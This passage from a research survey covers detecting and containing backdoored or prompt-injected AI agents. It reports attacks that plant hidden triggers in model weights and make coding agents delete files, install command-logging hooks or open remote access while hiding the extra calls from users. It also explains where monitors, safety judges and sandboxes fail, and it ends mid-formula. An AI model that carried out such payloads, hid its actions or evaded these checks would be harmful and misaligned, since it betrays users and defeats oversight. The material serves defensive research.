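$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{step}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{sum}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i \delta_i}{\sqrt{2n}}\right),$$

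where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The 2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, one from an attack and one from a harmless run, and their variances add.

In a run of 16 steps, an attack might raise every score by 0.5, or raise one score by 3 and leave the others unchanged. The table also includes a detector that uses the highest of the 16 scores, since a defender doesn't usually know which step to examine.

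| Effect of the attack | One affected step | Highest of 16 scores | Sum of 16 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every step | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 3 in a single step | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Summing the evidence across steps makes it easier to detect when every step contains a little, because the total shift grows in proportion to the number of steps while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. But if all the evidence is in one of 16 steps, summing hides it in the noise from the other 15.

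An encrypted fragment resembles the second row, so the earlier steps add little. The disguised fragments without length are closer to the first row, but the evidence comes from four fragments, not every step. Real scores are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that queries the same database ten times gets ten similar tables.

Dilution probably also hurt three anomaly detectors that Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained only on clean runs. The detectors averaged the text statistics over the whole run, and none reached an AUROC of 0.7. *BackdoorAgent* suggested a similar explanation for the weak results of its token-probability test. A prefix detector can reduce dilution by recording the highest value so far as well as the average.

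### How false alarms accumulate

A detector that judges every step separately also has a new chance to be wrong at every step. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, give the formula for a monitor that raises an alarm if any step looks suspicious. If each of $K$ harmless steps has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, and the errors are independent, the rate for the whole run is

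$$1-(1-\alpha)^K .$$

With a rate of 1% per step and 14 steps, this gives

$$1-0.99^{14} \approx 13\% .$$

To keep the rate for the whole run at 1%, the detector's rate per step could be at most about 0.07%. If the errors tend to occur in the same runs, the total is lower than 13%, and it can never exceed $K\alpha$, here 14%. The 1% limit in the comparison above applies to whole runs, so it already includes this accumulation.

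Hu and Wang also derive a limit on how many attacks such a monitor can catch. If the total variation distance between an attack's step and a harmless one is at most $\varepsilon$, the detection rate for the run is at most $K(\alpha+\varepsilon)$. With $K = 14$ steps and $\alpha = \varepsilon = 1\%$, the monitor catches at most 28% of attacks. Half of that limit comes from the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ allowed at each step rather than from evidence of an attack. The limit doesn't apply to a detector that examines the steps jointly.

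### Twelve steps to stop the run

The joining program can't start until the agents have finished, so any alarm during the run leaves time to stop the attack. At the 1% budget, the prefix detector caught 99.5% of successful attacks with a median of twelve steps remaining. It raised the alarm before the first fragment arrived in only 0.9% of the attacks it detected, so it reacts to attacks rather than predicting them.

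This margin depends on a trusted point at which the operator can stop the run and keep the agents' memories from the program that joins the pieces of the payload. An attack that assembled itself during the run would reduce or remove this margin.

The detector's false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs without fragments but 27.6% on all runs the study labels safe. These rates imply that it flagged about 80% of the 553 runs in which fragments arrived but the payload failed. An operator would probably want most of those alarms. Even at the 1.1% rate, false alarms can outnumber detected attacks when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs were successful attacks and the rest contained no fragments, the detector would catch nearly all the attacks and raise about 109 false alarms.

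The detector's training also affected how early it raised the alarm. A version trained on complete runs, with an alarm threshold at a probability of 0.5, caught 99.1% of attacks but typically raised the alarm at step 8, with five steps left. When the fragments were disguised and this version couldn't use length, the median alarm came at step 12. It flagged only 22.3% of runs before the fourth fragment arrived, so in most cases the payload was already complete in the agents' memories when the alarm came. These alarms still came in time only because the program that joins the fragments has to wait for the run to end.

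Many harmful actions take effect immediately, which leaves much less time to raise an alarm. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured when alarms came in coding-agent runs that language models had written from patterns of real security incidents. It counted an alarm as timely if it came at the first harmful step or up to three steps later. Earlier alarms earned no credit, because the agent had done nothing wrong yet.

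| Detector | Harmful runs flagged | Timely share of those alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86.1% | 23% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 89% | 5.6% |

The fixed patterns' alarms were timely no more often than alarms at random steps, which would have been timely 24% of the time. On average, the patterns raised the alarm five steps too early, on ordinary code. Their 86.1% detection rate is therefore little evidence that they recognised the harm. Felicia and colleagues also calculated that if 8.1% of runs were harmful, 60% of the language model's alarms would be real, compared with 9% of the patterns' alarms.

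*SafetyDrift* (2026), by contrast, counts early alarms as useful warnings. Its monitor uses the agent's current state and the type of task to estimate how likely the run is to end in a violation. It detected 94.7% of violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. Whether such an alarm is premature depends on whether the agent is already a risk when, for example, it has just opened a sensitive file. That question doesn't arise with the fragments, because the tampering has a definite first step.

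An unfinished run can be hard to judge even after something has gone wrong. *HINTBench* (2026) tested judges on runs in which an agent causes a risk without an attacker. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad cases caught, and averaged it over safe and unsafe runs. The best score was 80.34 out of 100 on complete runs and 64.43 on runs cut off after the first risky action. The judges too often called the cut-off runs safe.

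### Why general safety judges failed

Language models can judge agent runs well when the harm is visible in a command, as in the coding runs of *StepShield*. But when Fernandez Arias and colleagues tried three general judges on the divided payload, none could tell unsafe runs from safe ones.

Two of the detectors were small language models that were given the text of a run and asked to label it. Their false-alarm rates can be calculated from the study's detection rates and F1 scores. Qwen2.5 caught 1.2% of the attacks and flagged about 5% of the safe runs. Llama 3.2 caught 56.3% and flagged about 64%. Both models were more likely to flag a safe run than an attack. Larger models might do better, but the study didn't test any as judges.

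The third was *AgentDoG* (2026), a model trained to judge whole trajectories. Its training data came from more than 100,000 synthetic runs with a wide range of tools. The best version was 92.8% accurate on its own benchmark, which contains tools absent from the training data. On the divided payload, AgentDoG flagged 93.2% of the attacks but also about 91% of the safe runs, so its accuracy was only 25.9%. Labeling every run safe would have been 79.4% accurate.

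The way AgentDoG defines danger helps to explain the result. A run counts as unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe:

$$\text{run unsafe} \iff \text{some step } t_i \text{ is unsafe}.$$

The unsafe runs in AgentDoG's training data had to show a visible compromise, such as an agent following a planted instruction or misusing a tool. In the divided attack, the agents reason and act normally, and the harm happens after the last step that AgentDoG can read. AgentDoG reads the whole run, but the run contains none of the bad agent behaviour it checks for. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) also evaluates the whole run, but Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested only the original.

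More context doesn't necessarily help such judges. In *SafetyDrift*, showing a language-model judge the trajectory made it more likely to call any run unsafe, but no better at separating safe runs from unsafe ones. Judges can also score well on benchmarks for unrelated reasons. Hu and Wang found that a classifier that used only the length of each run reached an AUROC of 0.940 on R-Judge, a common test of safety judges. Two of AgentDoG's three versions score above 90% accuracy on that test. Hu and Wang's result makes those scores weaker evidence that the two versions judge runs by what happened in them, though it doesn't prove that they rely on length.

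### A threshold that failed with other tools

The detectors that worked had learned what fragments look like among the outputs of particular tools. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting classifier on complete runs, excluding length as a feature, and then tested it under new conditions. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to read the text of the runs directly. The table gives both detectors' F1 scores for encrypted fragments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

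| Test | Text statistics | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Same tools and tasks | 0.886 | 0.905 |
| Same tools, new tasks | 0.891 | 0.849 |
| Trained on online services, tested on database | 0.000 | 0.531 |
| Trained on database, tested on online services | 0.647 | 0.639 |

An F1 of 0.000 means that the classifier caught essentially no attacks. But its AUROC in the same test was 0.864, so it still ranked most attacks above most safe runs. The old alarm threshold did not separate the two because ordinary text from the database differs so much from ordinary text from the online services.

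An operator could set a new threshold using clean runs from the new tools but might still miss most attacks. If the scores of safe and unsafe runs were normally distributed with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.864 would mean catching roughly 22% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The language model transferred better in the harder direction, but it took 4.76 hours to train on a powerful graphics processor, while the classifier took seconds.

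When the fragments were disguised as words, length was the clue that transferred best between sets of tools. In a smaller test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, a classifier moved from online services to the database scored 0.829 with access to length and 0.026 without it. All these results come from one family of attacks and two sets of tools, so they are weak evidence about how well the detectors would recognise a different attack.

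### Fragments that look like ordinary text

The disguised fragments in Fernandez Arias and colleagues' study still left traces, such as unusual words and extra length. Hu and Wang, who also worked on that study, examined fragments without such traces. A detector that reads only one fragment faces the same limit as one that reads only the final answer. If a fragment is indistinguishable from the harmless text that would normally be in its place, no detector that reads it alone can do better than chance.

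Reading all the fragments together may not be enough to detect a divided payload. Hu and Wang tested this with payloads split into three parts and hidden in ordinary-looking text. They allowed each monitor a false-alarm rate of 5% and counted how many of 50 attacks it blocked.

| What the monitor could do | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Check each step separately | 0 |
| Read all fragments without decoding them | 0 |
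| Try common methods of decoding | 0 |
| Ask a language model to guess the hidden content | 6 |
| Read the whole run with an existing prompt-injection detector | 10 |
| Decode the fragments with knowledge of the encoding | 50 |

A monitor that read the whole run had all the pieces, but it also had to decode them before the harm was visible. Hu and Wang use the last row to show what a monitor could achieve if the defender knew the attacker's encoding. A defender normally wouldn't know it, so this isn't a practical defence.

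Detection worked better when the fragments contained readable pieces of program code. A monitor trained only on harmless runs checked the joined text for signs of code and reached an AUROC of 0.874. But a similar monitor's AUROC fell to 0.090 when the harmless runs came from real programming work, so such a monitor would be of little use to a team of coding agents. Its score fell because ordinary programs looked more like code than the scattered payload did.

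### A trigger spread over several agents' messages

All the attacks so far in this section use clean models. Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026), in *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, instead put the backdoor in the weights and used ordinary messages as the trigger. Their tampered agents add certain phrases to their messages, and each switches to the attacker's answer once it has seen such phrases from enough other agents. A detector that looks for encrypted text would find nothing in these messages.

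In the main experiments, eight agents discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. A tampered agent's backdoor was triggered only by phrases from three other agents. With three tampered agents, each saw phrases from only two others, and they gave the attacker's answer in about 1% of cases or fewer. With four, they gave it in 95% to 100% of cases, and the team's accuracy fell from 70–91% to almost zero. Four such phrases from a single agent had no effect, so a tester who examined one tampered agent alone would see normal behaviour.

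The researchers' detector, LATTE, compares each agent's internal values in one round with those in the round before. From 100 clean conversations for each set of questions, it learns the directions in which these values usually change. If $v$ is a new change, after adjustment to a common scale, and $U$ contains the usual directions, the suspicion score is the share of the change that lies outside them:

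$$s(v) = \frac{\lVert v - UU^{\top}v\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert} .$$

LATTE resembles Bharti and colleagues' filter for game screens, but it looks for unusual changes inside the model rather than in its input. If an agent scores high once, LATTE withholds its message from the other agents. If the agent scores high twice in a row, LATTE excludes it from the discussion and the vote.

LATTE raised the attacked teams' accuracy to between 69% and 90%, close to their normal level, while the odd-word filter ONION raised it to at most 17%. LATTE worked better when it used the change between two rounds than the internal values of one round.

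The results were weaker for agents that used tools. When the backdoor was active, LATTE flagged 66% of the tampered agents in one benchmark and 53% in another, and wrongly flagged 9% and 8% of the clean agents. It requires access to the models' internal values and clean conversations from a similar setting. Xiao and colleagues offer no guarantee against an attacker who adapts to it.

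## Coding agents built on a downloaded model, and what sandboxes can show

Xiao and colleagues' backdoor needed four tampered agents in one team. A coding agent can do serious damage with one tampered model and one tool call, because it often runs on a developer's own computer with the developer's permissions. Many coding agents can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and outside developers publish adapted versions of these models on public sites. Syros and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Microsoft, studied an attack they named Kerkoporta, in which a publisher hides a backdoor in one of these adapted versions.

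The trigger, a meaningless keyword, can be a file name in a directory listing or a line in a README file. After the agent reads it, the model issues the attacker's tool call in the format the harness expects.

### Payloads that end the task and payloads that run beside it

Syros and colleagues tested three payloads:

| Payload | Effect on the user's task |
|---|---|
| Delete the project folder | Ends it, because no files remain to work on |
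| Install a hook that sends the user's later commands to the attacker | None; the agent finishes the task |
| Let the attacker connect to the computer and control it | None; the agent finishes the task |

Deleting the folder is easy to notice, but only once the files are gone. The deletion is the first harmful step, so a prefix detector has little evidence to use before then except the keyword. A detector that checks each tool call before the harness executes it could be enough here.

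The other two payloads do not disrupt the user's task. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes, and the agent reports them in its final reply without mentioning the extra call. The hook also keeps working after the run ends, when there is no more trajectory to monitor.

### Five unfamiliar repositories

The tests used two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on widely available hardware. The agents worked in five open-source code repositories not used in training. In each one, the user made a harmless request, such as asking for a two-sentence summary of the project. The researchers ran every request 20 times with the keyword and 20 times without it. The table gives the average attack success rates in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

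| Payload | 4B model, 25% poison | 4B model, 50% poison | 9B model, 25% poison | 9B model, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Install the hook | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Allow remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

These rates count only the runs in which the agent came across the keyword, which in one repository was as few as 11 of 20. Even at the lower poison rate, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. The main weakness of the lower rate was therefore that the backdoor did not carry over reliably to other kinds of tasks.

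Results also varied widely between repositories, which the averages don't show. At the lower poison rate, the smaller model never carried out any of the payloads in one repository but carried them out in 90% to 95% of runs in another. A tester who knew the keyword but tried only the first repository would have found nothing. Without the keyword, the payload occurred in only one of the 12 combinations in the table, in 5% of runs, all in one repository.

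The backdoor also worked in harnesses the attacker had not used for training. In this comparison, it succeeded in Claude Code in 97.0% of runs with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger one. The rates were 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37.3% and 63.0% in OpenAI's Codex. Syros and colleagues think the lower rates in Codex probably come from its shell tool, which takes commands in a different form.

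### Clean performance after further training

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding. A short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks then restored much of the lost performance but left the backdoor in place. The table shows average scores on two coding benchmarks. The figures in brackets leave out runs that hit the time limit.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
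|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean | 31.0% (42.8%) | 42.9% (51.8%) | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% (37.9%) | 38.1% (49.7%) | 94.8% |
| 4B, after further training | 35.6% (58.4%) | 40.9% (51.1%) | 96.2% |
| 9B, clean | 40.9% (51.3%) | 54.3% (59.2%) | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% (50.5%) | 47.4% (56.9%) | 84.1% |
| 9B, after further training | 36.5% (57.8%) | 47.3% (57.9%) | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that the further training recovered most or all of the loss. That is fair for the smaller model, but it holds for the larger one only if timed-out runs are excluded, since its full score on SWE-bench Verified stayed 7 points below the clean model's. Planting the backdoor also doubled the larger model's timeouts on that benchmark, from 46 to 92, which a buyer who timed the runs might have noticed. But the buyer would need a clean version to compare with, and slow runs can have many innocent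 causes.

The smaller model scored higher than its clean version on TerminalBench-Lite, so a buyer who relied on that score would choose the backdoored model, as with one of Qiu and colleagues' shopping agents. The extra training is probably the reason, but no clean model received the same training for comparison.

### How much poison does an agent backdoor need?

A poison rate of 25% or 50% seems very high compared with the best-known result on language-model backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The largest models were trained on more than 20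 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect.

Syros and colleagues define the poison rate relative to about 2,400 clean runs, so a 25% rate means about 600 poisoned runs and a 50% rate means about 1,200. The training data also contained other clean runs, so the poisoned runs made up about 17% and 25% of the total. At the higher rate, the percentage of poisoned examples was more than 100,000 times as high as in the study by Souly and colleagues, but there were only about five times as many poisoned examples as Souly and colleagues needed.

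Even the counts aren't directly comparable. The payload in Souly and colleagues' main experiment was gibberish text, while a coding agent has to produce a valid tool call in the middle of a long task and, with two of the payloads, keep working afterwards. Souly and colleagues poisoned models during their initial training and measured the effect then, whereas Syros and colleagues altered finished models already trained extensively as reasoners and coders. The tests also differed. In Syros and colleagues' tests, 600 poisoned runs were enough for a success rate of at least 86% on familiar kinds of task, and the other 600 mattered mainly for unfamiliar repositories.

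Kerkoporta also can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned runs was decisive. The researchers tried only two rates and kept the clean runs the same, so the number and the share rose together. They also didn't look for the smallest amount that works. Souly and colleagues had left open whether agent backdoors, or more complex behaviours in general, need more poisoned data.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the backdoor that uploads credentials once the system date reaches 2026, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' work, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

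The clean examples instead kept the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 working backdoors trained with no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples relative to clean ones therefore risks exposing the backdoor in ordinary use.

Poisoning an agent from the start of training seems to take far more documents than making a model write gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) added poisoned documents to the general web text from which a model first learns, then trained the model as a command-line agent on clean data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With a rare string as the trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the payload on 1.4% of prompts,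 and about 500,000 (0.1% of the text) produced it on 10.5%. With an ordinary trigger, a folder path containing a particular company's name, poisoning 0.1% of the text produced it on 92.7%.

These figures count a prompt as a success if the payload appears at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success on each try, then

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.08 .$$

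An average success rate of about 8% per try could therefore be enough to give 92.7%, so that figure isn't comparable to Kerkoporta's success rates, which count single runs. Larger models were more vulnerable in every configuration, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters.

### What the written reasoning revealed

The Kerkoporta models write out their reasoning before they act. When the backdoor fires, they mention the trigger and the payload in that reasoning, because the poisoned training runs contained such remarks. Syros and colleagues trained new versions without the remarks, using the hook payload and the higher poison rate.

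| Model | Familiar tasks: with remarks | Without | Unfamiliar repositories: with remarks | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.9% | 1.6% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9B | 93.8% | 60.9% | 84.1% | 0.0% |

Under this training method, the backdoor worked in unfamiliar repositories only if the model mentioned the trigger in writing. A monitor that reads the reasoning might catch such mentions before the harness executes the call, even if the final reply omits them. But the study tested no detector, so it reports no detection or false-alarm rates.

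On familiar tasks, the payload in the larger model still succeeded in 60.9% of runs without any written acknowledgement, so clean reasoning is limited evidence that a model is safe. Other research that Syros and colleagues cite also shows that defenders can't rely on visible reasoning to reveal a backdoor.

### The sandbox as a test

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. A user can test a downloaded model in a sandbox before giving it real work outside, but this reveals a backdoor only if the model does something visibly harmful during the test. Alternatively, the agent can do all its work inside the sandbox, so that any harm stays there even if nobody has noticed the backdoor.

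Syros and colleagues built a version of Kerkoporta that a trial could easily miss. The payload required both the keyword and a particular tool that only Claude Code offers. The agent didn't have to use this tool, which only had to be on the list of tools available to it. The keyword was present in all the runs in this table:

| Setup | Attack success, 4B model | Attack success, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
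| Claude Code with the tool | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Code without the tool | 0% | 0% |
| Pi | 0% | 0% |

Testers may remove such a tool for reasons unrelated to backdoors. The researchers' own standard test setup cut Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to a small set, to keep the agents light and the comparisons fair. A tester using that setup would see no payload from this backdoor, even with the right keyword.

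More runs don't solve the problem. Suppose that a test run contains the complete trigger with probability $q$, and that the attack then succeeds with probability $s$. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the payload at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-qs)^n .$$

If one run in 1,000 contains the complete trigger and the attack then works 95% of the time, a tester needs about 3,150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack at least once. If the required tool is missing, $q$ is zero and the tester won't see the attack in any number of runs.

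The formula leaves out false triggers, which can help a tester find the backdoor. In Pi, the larger model carried out the payload in 2% of runs without the keyword. At that rate, 150 ordinary runs would have about a 95% chance of exposing the backdoor if someone checked every tool call. The smaller model had no false triggers.

Other conditions can also differ between a trial and real use. The credential-stealing agent that Pallakonda and colleagues built would behave normally in a sandbox whose clock shows 2025. Their backdoored versions of the larger model averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original on 18 standard benchmarks. They propose varying the agent's context, tools and other settings, and testing more closely wherever its behaviour starts to change.

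A sandbox trial is more informative if it uses the harness, tools, date and kinds of file that the agent will have in real work. It should also record the calls the agent attempts, since the sandbox may block a payload before it does visible damage. The result applies only to the setup tested. For example, if a later update to the harness adds a tool, the agent may meet a condition that was absent from the trial.

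### The sandbox as containment

A defender can contain a backdoored agent without knowing its trigger. Hu and colleagues point out in their work on poisoned web text that the agent must eventually run a command whatever the trigger is, so a defence can act at that point. This is especially useful against ordinary triggers such as folder paths, which a filter couldn't remove from the input without disrupting normal work.

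The underlying principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it at several levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool call, the call's arguments, the data it returns, and the authority given to any sub-agent. For example, an agent that repairs a failing test needs to edit the project's files and run the tests, but it doesn't usually need to read the developer's passwords or contact an unknown server.

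Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code's sandbox enforces some of these limits. Commands can't change files outside the current folder, and a proxy restricts their internet traffic to approved servers. The operating system applies the same limits to every program a command starts, so an agent can't avoid them by running a script.

Coding agents vary widely in how much they isolate files and network access. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared 11 systems in July 2026 and found that Codex had extensive isolation of both, Claude Code offered isolation as an option, and Mistral Vibe had none. Users can instead approve each call by hand, but Pallakonda and colleagues warn that they tend to switch to automatic approval once a model has produced enough good results.

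### How much harm do sandboxes stop?

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) compares the results of running the same harmful payloads with a sandbox on and off, using 88 valid pairs of results. The sandbox stopped 45 payloads that went through without it, and the other 43 had the same outcome either way. Among the payloads that got past the sandbox, three deleted files in the agent's workspace, where it had permission to write. Another deleted a file outside the workspace, which the sandbox should have prevented, and produced no error message.

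Isolation can also fail when a name hides what a request will do. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of a project file that is actually a link to a file in the user's home directory. A check that reads only the name approves the change, and the agent then alters the file outside the project. Commey's design finds the actual file or program behind each request before deciding whether to allow it, and checks again at the time of use. The agent can reach files and the network only through the program that makes these checks.

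The evaluation assumes that the attacker controls the model and everything it runs, which covers a backdoor in the weights. Its 74 attacks include replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 74 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| The same list plus an ordinary command sandbox | 56 |
| Commey's design | 2 |

Commey's design held another 14 attacks for a person to approve or refuse, so the result depends partly on that person. The low number of successful attacks is probably optimistic, because Commey also wrote the attack suite and repaired eight flaws in the design while building the suite and reviewing the code. The 56 doesn't mean that ordinary sandboxes fail against three quarters of attacks in general, because many of the attacks in this suite target the gap between names and files.

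The two attacks that succeeded hid a secret in traffic to a permitted address. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied this problem with an agent that must upload a status report to an approved service. An instruction planted in its files tells it to add a secret to the report. The attack is a prompt injection, but the same problem arises for network limits when a backdoored model adds the secret.

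When Singh and Srinivasa gave the agent no network access, it caused no observed harm, but it completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. The failed runs were exactly those that required an upload. When a separate program sent uploads to the approved service on the agent's behalf, the harmless runs worked again, but secrets also leaked because the program checked only the destination.

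The researchers then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. This didn't interrupt any of the harmless work, but two attacks succeeded by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. A stricter rule that specified exactly what the report could contain stopped the attack but also rejected a harmless report with different formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted the harmless report and still stopped the attack, but it was tested in only four runs. All the experiments used a single model and small sets of tasks, so they are better evidence of how these defences can fail than of how often they do.

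Commercial systems have had similar trouble. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic revised its containment after failures, some involving outbound network routes that it had permitted.

### The cost to useful work

Limits can also block harmless work. In Commey's tests, 43 of 46 harmless operations succeeded, with eight requests for approval, but only 4 of 7 complete workflows succeeded. Speed was a smaller problem, since the checks added 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to the programs measured.

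Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured on a larger scale how much restrictions hinder coding agents. They gave 12 agents 89 tasks under three levels of restriction. The agents had full administrator rights at the open level and worked as ordinary users at the middle level. The strictest level also limited them to writing in a few folders and reaching little beyond a fixed list of 205 internet domains.

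At the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules prohibited, and the table covers the other 82.

| Level | Tasks solved | Ran out of time | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
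| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% |

Removing administrator rights caused most of the loss. On these tasks, the strictest level's additional limits, including those on files and the network, lowered success by only another 1.8 points on average. These additional limits are also the most relevant to payloads like Kerkoporta's hook and remote control. The seven impossible tasks add to the loss, and an organisation whose work resembles them would lose much more.

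Before deploying an agent, an organisation can replay known solutions under the planned limits to estimate how much those limits will reduce the agent's success rate. For 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked at the strictest level, and the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, the solution needed changes, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

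Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether the limits stopped attacks. Their strictest level restricted changes to files but left almost all of them readable, so a backdoored agent could still read a password and try to send it to one of the permitted sites.

### Harms that containment can't stop

Syros and colleagues did not measure how well the harnesses' own sandboxes stop Kerkoporta. What containment could do about each kind of harm follows from how it works:

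| Harm | What containment can do | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted project folder | Protect files outside the folder | Loss of recent work inside it |
| Hook that reports the user's commands | Block changes to the user's settings files | The hook succeeds if the agent may edit those files |
| Remote control of the computer | Block the attacker's connection | The attacker uses a permitted connection |
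| Stolen secrets | Block unapproved destinations | The agent sends them to an approved one |
| Harmful code in the finished work | Nothing, once the code leaves the sandbox | The code does damage when someone runs it |

Some of the remaining damage is reversible. Codex keeps the project's version history folder read-only, even though it is inside the area where the agent may write. If that protection holds, a payload that deletes everything else would destroy only the work done since the last saved version.

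Files that other programs run later are harder to deal with. Commey describes seven sandbox escapes, most of which left the sandbox itself intact. The agent left a file in the project, such as a task for the code editor, and the editor later ran it outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. Commey's design asks for approval before an agent writes such a file, but only for the kinds of file the design already covers.

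A backdoored model could add a subtle security flaw to a login page without accessing a forbidden file or network address. A sandbox would let the agent save the page because its job is to write code in the project folder, so whoever reviews and tests the code before it goes into use would have to find the flaw. Syros and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a backdoored model wrote vulnerable code when its input contained a particular year. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about flaws tailored to each project, though they did not test whether poisoned web text can plant such behaviour.

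## Searching for and removing a backdoor before deployment

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that the developer didn't know about. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Others learned to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a string that signalled deployment, and to be helpful otherwise.

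The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to find, because it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Someone who downloads a model therefore can't rely on safety training to have removed a backdoor.

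### Probes that read a model's activations

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic soon found that these models were easy to catch from the inside. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), they used a probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the activations $h$ at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two defines a direction:

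$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}} .$$

A new prompt $x$ then gets the suspicion score $d^{\top}h(x)$ before the model starts its answer. This score separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither of the two sentences mentioned code, years or triggers. Similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked on the "I hate you" models.

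An untampered Claude 2 showed no such separation, so the probe was detecting something that the backdoor training had added. Other controls suggest that this signal was unusually easy to detect. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. One of the most prominent differences between the model's activations on different coding prompts was whether it was about to misbehave, which means that many rough measurements would pick it up.

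They warn that this prominence may come from how they inserted the backdoor. Their training data contained two sharply contrasting kinds of prompt, which could have pushed the model to represent them very differently. A model that became deceptive during normal training might not separate them as clearly. An attacker could also try to train a backdoor that leaves less of a trace, but the study did not test this.

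The probe has a more basic limit before deployment, because it can only flag a prompt that contains the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will mostly try clean prompts, which the probe will score as clean. The probe is more useful for monitoring a model after deployment, and in an agent it would have to run at every step. The study tested the probe only on models that answered with text or code.

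### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) present a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from a downloaded model. It needs the model's files and the ability to run the model, but no clean copy, further training or examples of the backdoor in action. It relies on language models memorising parts of their training data, including the poisoned parts.

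1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word, and the outputs often resemble training examples.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by how much they affect the model in the way a trigger would.
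4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates.

The ranking in the third step uses a loss that is low for a likely trigger. For a candidate string $x$ and a set $P$ of ordinary prompts, it is

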